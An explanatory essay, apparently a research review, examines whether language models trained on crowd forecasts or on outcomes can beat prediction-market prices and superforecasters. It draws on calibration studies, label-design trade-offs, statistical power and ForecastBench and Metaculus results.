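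The model's forecasts still seem to have contained some information that the market prices didn't. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share per question on whichever side the model favoured, at one cent above the market price. The trained model made a profit of $52 on bets that cost $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

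A forecaster can make money this way while being less accurate than the market. If the true chance is 60%, the price is 50% and the model's forecast is 90%, buying Yes is a good bet, but the model is off by 30 points and the market by 10. The profits are also simulated. Even the untrained model made money, which could mean that some quoted prices were out of date and nobody could have traded at them.

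More recently, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. During training, the model chose its own searches and read web pages, while filters removed anything published after the forecast date. The reward was again based on the Brier score, and the model had no access to the market price.

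On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model though no longer Anthropic's best. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than every model in the comparison. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had excluded any with a price below 10% or above 90%. The crowd found them hard too, but on the 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%, it scored 0.232, much better than the trained model's 0.274.

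When Afifi and colleagues let the models look up the market price, the models' scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the crowd. None reliably beat the crowd. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned to predict outcomes from a market's trading history. The latest price had a clearly better Brier score than any of these models.

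Several other projects have compared outcome-trained models mainly with other LLMs, so their rankings don't show how the models compare with a crowd. According to Afifi and colleagues, a team led by Scott Jeen trained a 120-billion-parameter LLM on about 10,000 questions, and it did marginally better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training improved its score by 7 points when it had research material to read and by only 3 when it didn't. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 449 Metaculus questions. The model beat several much larger ones but clearly lost to one with 120 billion parameters.

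The best case for a trained model beating a market comes from company mergers. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o with several baselines, including the probability implied by market prices. The fine-tuned model had the lowest Brier score under all three of the paper's weighting schemes. But all three schemes change how much each deal counts, which can give an accurate market a poor score. One scheme gives successful and failed deals equal total weight. If 90% of deals succeed and the market gives every deal a 90% chance, its ordinary Brier score is 0.09. With equal weights, its score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Another scheme gives extra weight to deals whose outcomes market prices had implied were unlikely, which worsens the market's score even more.

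### What outcome-trained models suggest about imitation

None of these models learned from crowd forecasts, but their results are still relevant to the limit on a model's accuracy. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model trained on outcomes could lose to the crowd only if the crowd had information the model lacked. Turtel and colleagues' gap of 0.039 would then mean that this private information helped the market by 0.039 more than the market's errors hurt it, which corresponds to shifting the forecast on a typical question by about 20 percentage points.

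The real figure is probably smaller, because some of the gap must come from imperfect training. A stronger LLM might extract more information from the same headlines. But a model trained to copy Polymarket prices from those headlines would probably also have lost to the market, because it would lack the same information and learn the market's shared errors.

A model trained to match crowd forecasts could still beat one trained on outcomes when training data are limited. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between training on outcomes and training on market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. The survey lists several methods that use outcomes to reward event forecasts and only one that uses market prices.

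### The missing experiment

No study on arXiv seems to have trained a model on crowd forecasts alone and then scored both the model and the crowd on outcomes. Levy trained on crowd forecasts alone but didn't score both on outcomes. The Autocast models and a later system by Danny Halawi and colleagues learned from a mixture of crowd forecasts and outcomes.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would train two copies of one LLM on the same questions and news, one with crowd forecasts as labels and the other with outcomes. They would need to use a training method that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, and to set the length of training in advance instead of using outcomes to choose the best version. They would then collect new questions, record the crowd's forecast when they gathered the news, and remove any article that quoted that forecast. Once the questions resolved,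 they would compare the Brier scores of both copies, the untrained LLM and the crowd.

Training both copies matters because the pattern of results would help to show what was holding the imitator back:

| Copy trained on crowd forecasts | Copy trained on outcomes | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the crowd | Beats the crowd | The crowd is noisy, or overreacts to what it knows |
| Beats the crowd | Loses to the crowd | There were too few questions to learn from outcomes |
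| Loses to the crowd | Beats the crowd | The crowd has large shared errors |
| Loses to the crowd | Loses to the crowd | The crowd has private information, or training worked poorly |

Comparing the imitator with a simple baseline that gives the crowd's average forecast for each type of question, without any news, would also help check whether the imitator had learned to use evidence.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Levy could train a model with up to 7 billion parameters in two or three hours on a single high-end graphics processor. His thesis may already contain most of the data for a first attempt, since his test forecasts and prices date from October 2025 and many of those markets have probably closed. If he kept the forecasts, he could score both them and the prices against what happened.

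With only 128 test questions, though, the answer might be due to luck. Suppose the model and the price typically differ by 10 percentage points on events with about a 30% chance. Luck alone would then shift the difference between their Brier scores by around 0.008 in either direction. That is about as large as the 0.0075 gain in the earlier example where the crowd had more noise than private information.

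## Which of the crowd's errors does the model inherit, and can better labels remove them?

A model trained to match crowd forecasts inherits every crowd error it can predict from its input. These errors cancel when we compare the model with the crowd, but they limit how accurate the model can become. Several recent studies have estimated the most common of these errors by comparing past prices with outcomes on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people also bet real money on events.

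### Probabilities too close to 50%

An average of people's probabilities is too cautious when they have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that would justify 70% on its own. Their average is 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4 to 1) and forecast 84%. But if the two forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right.

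Market prices can also be too cautious. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on the two exchanges. For each topic and each length of time before the market closed, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

When a is near zero, a b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a b below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the estimates of b for Kalshi:

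| Topic | Final hour | 2 days to a week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A b of 1.83 means, if we ignore a, that a political contract priced at 70 cents has a true chance of about 82.5%. A model that learned to answer 70% would add 0.125² = 0.0156 to its Brier score, about twice the 0.0075 improvement from removing noise in the earlier favourable example. Across all of Kalshi's political markets, Le attributes 0.024 of a Brier score of 0.119 to poor calibration, compared with 0.001 or less for every other topic. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, with an average b of 1.45.

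The political figures are probably too high for a developer who gives every question equal weight. Le's estimates weight heavily traded markets more, and the largest political trades on Kalshi were at the most cautious prices (b was 1.74 for trades of over 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts). *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) instead used at most one price per contract per day, from the last ten days before closing. Its fitted line implies that political contracts priced at 70 cents paid out about 70% of the time. The line could miss an error in the middle of the range, because two thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90. Still, the two studies differ by more than 12 points on such contracts, so a developer would need to check the specific prices used as labels.

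### Overpriced long shots

Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. The bias appeared in every year and at every level of trading volume, so heavier trading doesn't remove it. However, the estimated bias for early 2025 was less than half that for 2024.

Mispricing that causes large losses for bettors can add very little to a forecaster's error. According to the study's fitted line, Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents paid out about 3.4% of the time. A model that answers 5% to such questions is off by 1.6 percentage points, which adds less than 0.0003 to its Brier score. Even if the contracts paid out only 2% of the time, it would add only 0.0009.

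On Polymarket the average error is smaller still, and its direction depends on the averaging method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, though the data are also consistent with a small gain. The loss was 6% when each market had equal weight. There was a 4% gain when the researchers grouped related markets, such as those on different candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight. The average gap between price and payout was under a quarter of a percentage point by all three methods.

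This small average can hide larger errors that partly cancel. Bets on long shots in politics lost 46% of the money spent on them, while bets on long shots in sports made a gain too uncertain to rule out a loss. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier research on some baseball and ice hockey betting found the opposite bias, with long shots too cheap. A model that can recognise a question's topic will learn each topic's error separately.

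### Fees and tied-up money

Fees can distort prices even if traders' beliefs are right on average. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, modelled a market whose price would equal the true chance without fees. A flat fee of 1 cent per contract pushed prices for the least likely outcomes about 15% below their true chances, because it discourages buyers of cheap contracts more than buyers of expensive ones. Kalshi's formula at the time charged 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract but only a third of a cent on a 5-cent one, and the distortion under it was about 3%. An event with a 2% chance would therefore trade at about 1.7 cents with the flat fee and 1.94 cents with Kalshi's.

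These errors are tiny, and they go in the wrong direction to explain why long shots are overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses on long shots in markets without reported fees.

Tying up money in a bet can have a much larger effect. Page and Clemen (2013) argue in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that traders who earn no interest on the money they commit will stay out of a market when its price is close to their own estimate. Suppose an event two years away has a 1% chance, and savings accounts pay 4% a year. If Yes costs 5 cents, a bet against the event costs 95 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of 4.2%. The same money in savings would gain 8.2% over the two years. Betting against the event pays better than saving only if Yes costs more than about 8.5 cents, so the price could stay 7.5 points too high even if every trader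 knew the true chance.

Page and Clemen confirmed in market data that the further away an outcome is, the more markets overprice long shots and underprice likely events. Le's estimates show a similar pattern. Averaged over topics and trade sizes, b rises from 0.99 in the final hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, a price of 10 cents would correspond to a chance of about 5%.

Tied-up money probably isn't the whole explanation. Some Polymarket events let traders back several bets with the same money, so betting against long shots takes less cash. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on long shots were no smaller in those events. Both exchanges have started paying interest on open positions, which should reduce the distortion from tied-up money. Metaculus forecasts avoid this distortion because forecasters don't have to commit money.

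### Why more questions don't help

Noise averages out as a model trains on more questions, but an error shared by all the labels doesn't. Suppose the crowd forecasts 70% on average for a certain kind of political question, with noise that has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true chance is 82.5%. After N questions, the average label has an expected squared error of 0.0156 + 0.01/N. This falls from 0.0256 for one question to 0.0157 for a hundred, but it can't fall below 0.0156, because more questions only bring the model's answer closer to 70%.

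The model also makes this error on questions that no crowd has forecast. It learns how strongly the crowd responds to a given amount of evidence, so it will be just as cautious about a new election.

### Recalibration and extremizing

The ways to remove shared errors all use information from after the crowd made its forecast, either outcomes or later prices. A model trained with them therefore does more than imitate the forecasts it is compared with.

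*Recalibration* means fitting a curve that converts past forecasts into the frequencies with which events happened, then applying that curve to new forecasts. *Extremizing* is a simple version with a single adjustable number, the exponent k:

new forecast = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an exponent of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.164), or 78%. The exponent plays the same role as Le's b when a is zero. Le credits a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues with showing that extremizing can improve cautious forecasts, and cites related 2014 work by Satopää and others on log-odds models.

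Fitting the exponent takes many resolved questions. If the forecasts are near 30% or 70% and the right exponent is 1.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.9/√N. Showing that the exponent differs from 1 by two standard errors then takes about 130 questions, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 800.

Those questions have to be independent, but many aren't, because one election can settle dozens of markets at once. When Le accounted for correlation between trades on the same event, the standard errors became about 50 times larger. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, 2,500 of those trades provided about as much information as one independent trade.

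Using a single exponent for all questions could also make some forecasts worse. An exponent of 1.83 suits Le's political prices but would worsen last-hour weather prices, which are already too extreme. Fitting a separate exponent for each combination of Le's six topics and nine time periods would take about 7,000 independent questions, at 130 per combination. Borrowing an exponent from other topics is risky too, because Le's model did poorly at predicting calibration for a topic left out of the data.

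A developer should normally fit the exponent to the trained model's forecasts, because the crowd may need a different one. In an earlier example, events had a true chance of 80% or 20%, and the crowd's forecasts, noisy but perfectly calibrated, were 68% or 32%. The right exponent for that crowd is 1, so recalibrating the labels would not change them. But a model trained on them would forecast 61% or 39%. An exponent of about 3.2 would turn these forecasts into 80% and 20% and lower the model's Brier score from 0.197 to 0.160.

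Some crowd forecasts have already been adjusted this way, as in the intelligence tournament. If a platform has applied the right exponent of 1.5 and the developer applies it again, an original 70% becomes 87% instead of 78%.

Extremizing also can't supply evidence that the crowd ignored. If the crowd always forecasts 50% when a regulator has sent a warning letter, extremizing leaves the forecast at 50% whatever the exponent. More flexible curves can move it, but they move every 50% forecast by the same amount, with or without a letter. The gains from recalibration can also be small even where a bias exists. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found clear pricing errors in markets on daily maximum temperatures, but simple recalibration gave no statistically significant improvement.

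### Later prices as labels

A developer can also train the model to predict what the crowd will say later. The model sees today's news, x, and its label is the price a month from now. Suppose the later price is right on average given everything known at that time, including x. Then

E[later price|x] = E[outcome|x],

so the best prediction of the later price is also the best prediction of the outcome. Today's crowd is no longer the limit, because its forecast isn't the label.

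Suppose the crowd overlooks a warning letter today and forecasts a 50% chance of a delay when the true chance is 70%. Over the next month, the company's problems either become obvious or go away. The price rises to 90% in three cases out of four and falls to 10% in the fourth. These later prices average 70%, so a model trained on them learns to forecast 70% on the day of the letter. They also vary less than outcomes do, with a variance of 0.12 instead of 0.21, so the developer needs 57% as many questions for the same precision.

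Lee and colleagues study this idea with a small network of events. Their example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by the following June. An intermediate test takes place in February and succeeds with probability π. The chance of final success is α if the test fails and β if it succeeds, so the true chance in December is (1 − π)α + πβ.

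The December price depends on the crowd's estimates of all three numbers. By February the test result is known, so the price depends only on the estimate of α or β. Averaging February prices over many similar questions replaces the crowd's estimate of π with the fraction of tests that succeeded.

For example, suppose α is 10%, β is 80% and π is 50%, which makes the true chance in December 45%. The crowd overestimates both α and β by 5 points and thinks π is 70%, so its December price is 64%. If we leave out random noise in the prices, the average label has these expected squared errors:

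| Similar questions | December price | February price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0361 | 0.1250 | 0.2475 |
| 10 | 0.0361 | 0.0148 | 0.0248 |
| 50 | 0.0361 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 500 | 0.0361 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 |

The December price is the best label for up to three questions, the February price for four to 49, and the outcome for more than 50. With the February price, the squared error can't fall below 0.0025 because that price still contains the crowd's 5-point error about α and β.

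Lee and colleagues' simulation follows the same steps but gives the crowd two kinds of error about each number, one that all forecasters share and one that depends on who took part. They averaged each kind of label over increasing numbers of simulated events, for three combinations of errors. Early prices were the best labels when there were few events, and outcomes were best when there were many. The intermediate price did best with a moderate number of events when the crowd was poor at estimating π. Outcomes became the best labels after fewer events when the shared errors were larger.

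The simulation shows that later prices can be better than both alternatives, but not how often, because Lee and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate different cases. They also averaged labels for identical events instead of training an LLM on questions that are only roughly alike.

Later prices aren't always less biased, either. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi prices became more accurate every day as closing approached, but the long-shot bias was about as strong at closing as it had been ten days earlier. In the temperature markets that Qiu and Qiu studied, likely outcomes became much more overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours. A model trained on prices from those hours would inherit that overpricing.

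The choice of date can introduce a new bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that later prices are especially useful when they have moved a long way and are close to 0% or 100%. But on a question such as "Will this happen by December?", the price can jump to 100% as soon as the event happens, while if it doesn't happen, the outcome usually stays uncertain until the deadline.

Suppose the true chance of each event is 30%, and half of the events that will happen do so in the first month. After that month, the price is 100% on 15% of the questions and about 18% on the rest, which averages to the correct 30%. If the developer kept only the prices close to 0% or 100%, every label would be 100%. Deciding in advance how long to wait before recording the price, and using every question, is safer.

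### Mixing crowd forecasts with outcomes

Lee and colleagues recommend using market prices alongside outcomes. The best balance depends on the number of similar questions. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and crowd forecasts are 5 points too high on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. After N questions, the expected squared errors are

average outcome: 0.21/N

average crowd forecast: 0.0025 + 0.0025/N.

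The outcomes become more accurate after about 83 questions. A mixture can be better than either because their random errors are independent:

| Similar questions | Outcomes only | Crowd only | Half of each | Best mixture | Weight on outcomes in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0028 | 0.0059 | 0.0024 | 12% |
| 83 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 92% |

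The Autocast models trained on averaged labels used the half-and-half version. This version works very well near the crossover but keeps half of the crowd's shared error, no matter how many questions there are.

The crossover depends on the size of the shared error. If we ignore noise in the crowd forecasts, the crossover equals the true chance times one minus the true chance, divided by the squared error. If political prices really are 12.5 points too low at 70 cents, outcomes become better labels than prices after about ten questions. For Kalshi contracts at 5 cents, where the error is 1.6 points, it takes about 130. With an error of a quarter of a point, as in the Polymarket averages, it would take several thousand. A developer can't choose the best weight without estimating the shared error, and that estimate requires outcomes.

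Lee and colleagues suggest a different mix, rewarding the model for predicting outcomes and penalizing it for moving away from the market price. The penalty could be smaller for markets with few participants, whose prices are noisier.

### Examples chosen for beating the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used outcomes to select their training examples. They had two LLMs write 16 answers to each question, with different prompts and news articles, and kept an answer only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's, meaning it was closer to what happened.

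Keeping only forecasts more accurate than the crowd's could teach a model to be overconfident, so Halawi and colleagues discarded any forecast more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, they would keep a forecast of 72% and turn it into a label of 66%. They would discard 80% as too far from the crowd's forecast and 55% as less accurate. Because of the averaging, no label was more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast, although Lee and colleagues describe the method as accepting anything up to 15 points away in the direction of the outcome.

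Even with these limits, the labels are probably slightly too extreme. Suppose the crowd correctly forecasts 70%, and the selected labels are 75% when the event happens and 65% when it doesn't. They average 72%, because the event happens more often than not. An ordinary mixture with 10% weight on the outcome would give labels of 73% and 63%, which average exactly 70% because the mixture moves the label further when the outcome is more surprising.

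Of the 73,632 answers, 13,253 passed the selection, and Halawi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 on the latest 6,000. Their final system combined three forecasts from this model with three from one without this training. On 914 later questions from five platforms, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the trained model and 0.149 for the crowd. It was somewhat too cautious, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4's safety training. Standard recalibration methods didn't help.

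Halawi and colleagues beat the crowd by averaging their system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd's four times as much weight. This required the crowd's forecast at the time of the test. The combined forecast scored 0.146, which was 0.003 better than the crowd alone. Combining the crowd's forecast with one from the system without a trained model scored 0.148, so about 0.002 of the gain came from training, though both combined scores have standard errors of about 0.002.

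The combination helped because the system and the crowd often disagreed. The Brier score of a weighted average of two forecasts is the weighted average of their scores minus a term proportional to the squared distance between them. Here, the weighted average of the scores is 0.8 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 0.179 = 0.155. The combination scored 0.146, so the two forecasts must have differed by about 24 points on a typical question, even though every training label was within 7.5 points of the crowd.

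On its own, the system also beat the crowd on a subset of forecasts, scoring 0.240 against 0.247. These were early forecasts with at least five relevant articles, on questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. Halawi and colleagues had chosen these three conditions on separate questions, which makes the result more credible. But the subset covers only 22% of the forecasts, and the lead is small. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, so neither the system nor the crowd did much better than that.

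## How can one tell whether a model is more accurate than the crowd?

A test that scores a model by its distance from the crowd can't detect an improvement on the crowd. Suppose the true chance of each event is 80% and the crowd forecasts 70%:

| Model's forecast | Squared distance from the crowd | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 70% (a copy of the crowd's) | 0 | 0.17 |
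| 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If we score these forecasts by how close they are to the crowd's, the most accurate and least accurate tie, and the copy of the crowd's forecast scores better than both. A developer who kept only the version closest to the crowd would therefore discard the most accurate one.

ForecastBench (2025), a major benchmark, scored forecasts on market questions against the crowd's forecast until each question resolved, and then against the outcome, according to its slides from a machine-learning conference. Any ranking that includes unresolved questions scored this way favours models that stay near the crowd.

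### How many resolved questions does it take?

Outcomes don't have this bias, but they are noisy. It helps to subtract the model's Brier score from the crowd's on each question and average the differences. A standard deviation of 0.1 is plausible for these differences. For example, the Brier scores of a 45% forecast and a 55% forecast always differ by 0.1, and the outcome determines which forecast scores better.

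Suppose the model's true gain over the crowd is 0.005. With 1,600 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.1/√1,600 = 0.0025, so the gain is two standard errors. But the measured gain would still fall short of significance about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes

N = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.005)² ≈ 3,100 questions.

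Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a gain of 0.0025 would take about 12,500 questions. Even in the opening example, where the model is exactly right every time and the crowd is always 10 points off, the test needs about 500. If the events have about a 30% chance of happening, detecting the gain of 0.0009 from removing noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would take around 7,300.

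These figures assume that the model and the crowd answer the same questions. If they answer different ones, chance differences between the questions add noise to the comparison. The score of a correct 80% forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24, so two forecasters answering separate sets of such questions would need about 36,000 questions each to detect a gain of 0.005. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in forecasters' scores to differences in question difficulty.

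### How a model can get a false lead

Questions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives the example of infection rates in several countries, which depend on many of the same factors. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 11,600 instead of 3,100. Giving related questions less weight partly corrects for this.

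A second danger is leaked answers. Researchers often test models on events that have already happened, because the outcomes are available immediately. Suppose a model is as accurate as a crowd with a Brier score of 0.17, but its search tool finds the answers to 3% of the questions. If it forecasts those perfectly, it appears to beat the crowd by 0.03 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust claims that LLMs have beaten superforecasters on past questions.

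Murphy took unusual care to keep later information out of the forecasts. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, an LLM checked each page's text for later information, the data tools stopped at the same date, and the software blocked websites likely to contain the answer. A different LLM then flagged only 1.5% of the search results that had got through, but the flagged results affected 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which the system had searched the web. Nobody knows how much they changed the forecasts.

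The crowd's forecast must also be made at the same time as the model's, or the model may score better only because it has newer information. ForecastBench, the largest public comparison of AI forecasters with crowds, has this problem.

### What ForecastBench's market questions measure

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and releases 500 questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict statistics, and half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Tournament entrants may use any tools, and they receive the crowd's forecast with each market question. That forecast is usually about ten days old by the time their own are due.

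Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's. An entrant who submits the market price gets an adjusted score of zero, and one who improves on the price gets a negative score. For the leaderboard, the institute adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100 on this index, and always answering 50% scores 50.

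The market score measures how much an entrant improves on the crowd, which is the right comparison, but not how well the entrant can forecast without seeing the crowd's forecasts. In October 2025 the best LLM on market questions was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was already out of date. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

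A forecaster can have a high correlation with the market price and still beat the market, for example by repeating a good price except on the few questions where they have better evidence. A model is more accurate than the market if its departures from the price improve its score.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, worked out what an entrant would score by submitting the price unchanged. These are the figures for August 2026, with the index converted back to approximate Brier scores:

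| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own LLM runs without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same LLMs with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Submitting the price in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Submitting the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from runs in which ForecastBench gave the same LLMs the same questions with and without the price. Across 2,916 matched pairs, seeing the price improved 29 of the 30 runs, typically by about 16 index points. The LLMs did barely better than always answering 50% when they couldn't see the price. When they could, their changes to it made their forecasts less accurate overall than the price itself. These LLMs couldn't search for news, though, so the comparison shows little about systems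 that can.

The ten-day delay also affects scores. On 3,175 resolved questions, the price in the prompt had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date had a score of 0.0767. This gap of 0.0076 is larger than the 0.005 gain that would take 3,100 questions to detect. An entrant could get the full 0.0076 improvement by looking up the latest price.

Index scores from different dates aren't comparable either. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' score on market questions at 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although their forecasts from July 2024 hadn't changed. The questions in the pool had become harder on average, which lowered everyone's index.

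### Has anyone beaten the market price?

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. The test corrects for the number of comparisons because, without a correction, about 13 of 527 entries that were exactly as accurate as the market would appear significantly more accurate by luck.

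Dominus writes that these entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the price on the due date. Some may have done worse only because their information was ten days old. Dominus provides a fairer comparison for the 273 entries on the public leaderboard. Of these, 204 did no better than the price in the prompt, while 239 did no better than the price on the due date. These counts don't account for luck, but they suggest that most entrants didn't improve on the price they were given.

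Two entries came close to beating the due-date price by a statistically significant margin. Cassi's entry from May 2026 was better by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' median was better by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Either difference would be significant if that entry were the only one tested. Dominus argues that we can treat each entry as if it were, because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

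This is a good argument in the superforecasters' case, because they are the benchmark's standard human comparison. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its high score on largely the same data. The correction exists to prevent the mistake of picking the best of many entries and then testing it as if it were the only one.

A different weakness of the superforecasters' result is that only 57 of the market questions they answered have resolved. The width of their interval implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.065. With that much noise, detecting a gain of 0.005 would still take about 1,300 questions.

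Most of the post's description of the benchmark agrees with ForecastBench's documents, including the age of the prices, the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty and the copying by GPT-4.5. The index values also follow from the published formula. The counts of 442 and zero have less support, since they come from Dominus's own analysis of the public data. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, similarly finds that leading LLMs added almost nothing to the market price over 25 rounds, and no more in 2026 than in 2024, while the superforecasters added much more. But it uses the same benchmark, so it is not independent confirmation.

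### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The p-value for the hypothesis of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

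A high p-value means the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable gap. On market questions, Cassi leads the superforecasters by about 0.005, and the intervals Dominus gives imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that lead. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

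A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also objected that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly reuse market prices. The first objection is strong, because teams have outperformed individuals in earlier research. The second applies to the superforecasters too, since they could also see the market prices and some cited them in their explanations.

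Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its written reasoning, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for instance by giving a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. That single example is weak evidence. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question was only 0.0064 better than the market's, and going to 100% improved their expected score only if the true chance was above 96%.

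The institute plans to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early October.

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament provides a cleaner comparison between AI systems and a small expert crowd. Ten professional forecasters and the AI systems ("bots") answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It had chosen those bots by their results on other questions, which avoids the selection problem that affects Cassi's result.

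The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been −20.03. The professionals were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The gap between the teams has narrowed, but 99 questions are too few to tell which is better now.

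In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Each season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can affect the rankings. If a hundred equally skilled forecasters answered fifty questions and their scores on each question varied independently by 0.1, the luckiest would appear to be about 0.035 better than average, seven times the gain of 0.005. Three AIs in the top five are harder to explain by luck, unless AIs made up a large share of the field. But the Cup ranks individual entrants, who aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so winning it doesn't show that an AI is more accurate than a crowd.

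### BLF and the old price

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), shows how hard it is to establish a lead over the crowd, even in a careful test. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to search for evidence in up to ten steps. After each step, the LLM updates a short summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The system runs this process five times and averages the log-odds. It then recalibrates the result using the outcomes of other questions.

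On 200 ForecastBench market questions from October and November 2025, BLF had a Brier score of 0.026, compared with 0.034 for the crowd. The difference was not statistically significant. BLF was very slightly less accurate than the crowd on the first 100 questions, and its whole lead came from the other 100.

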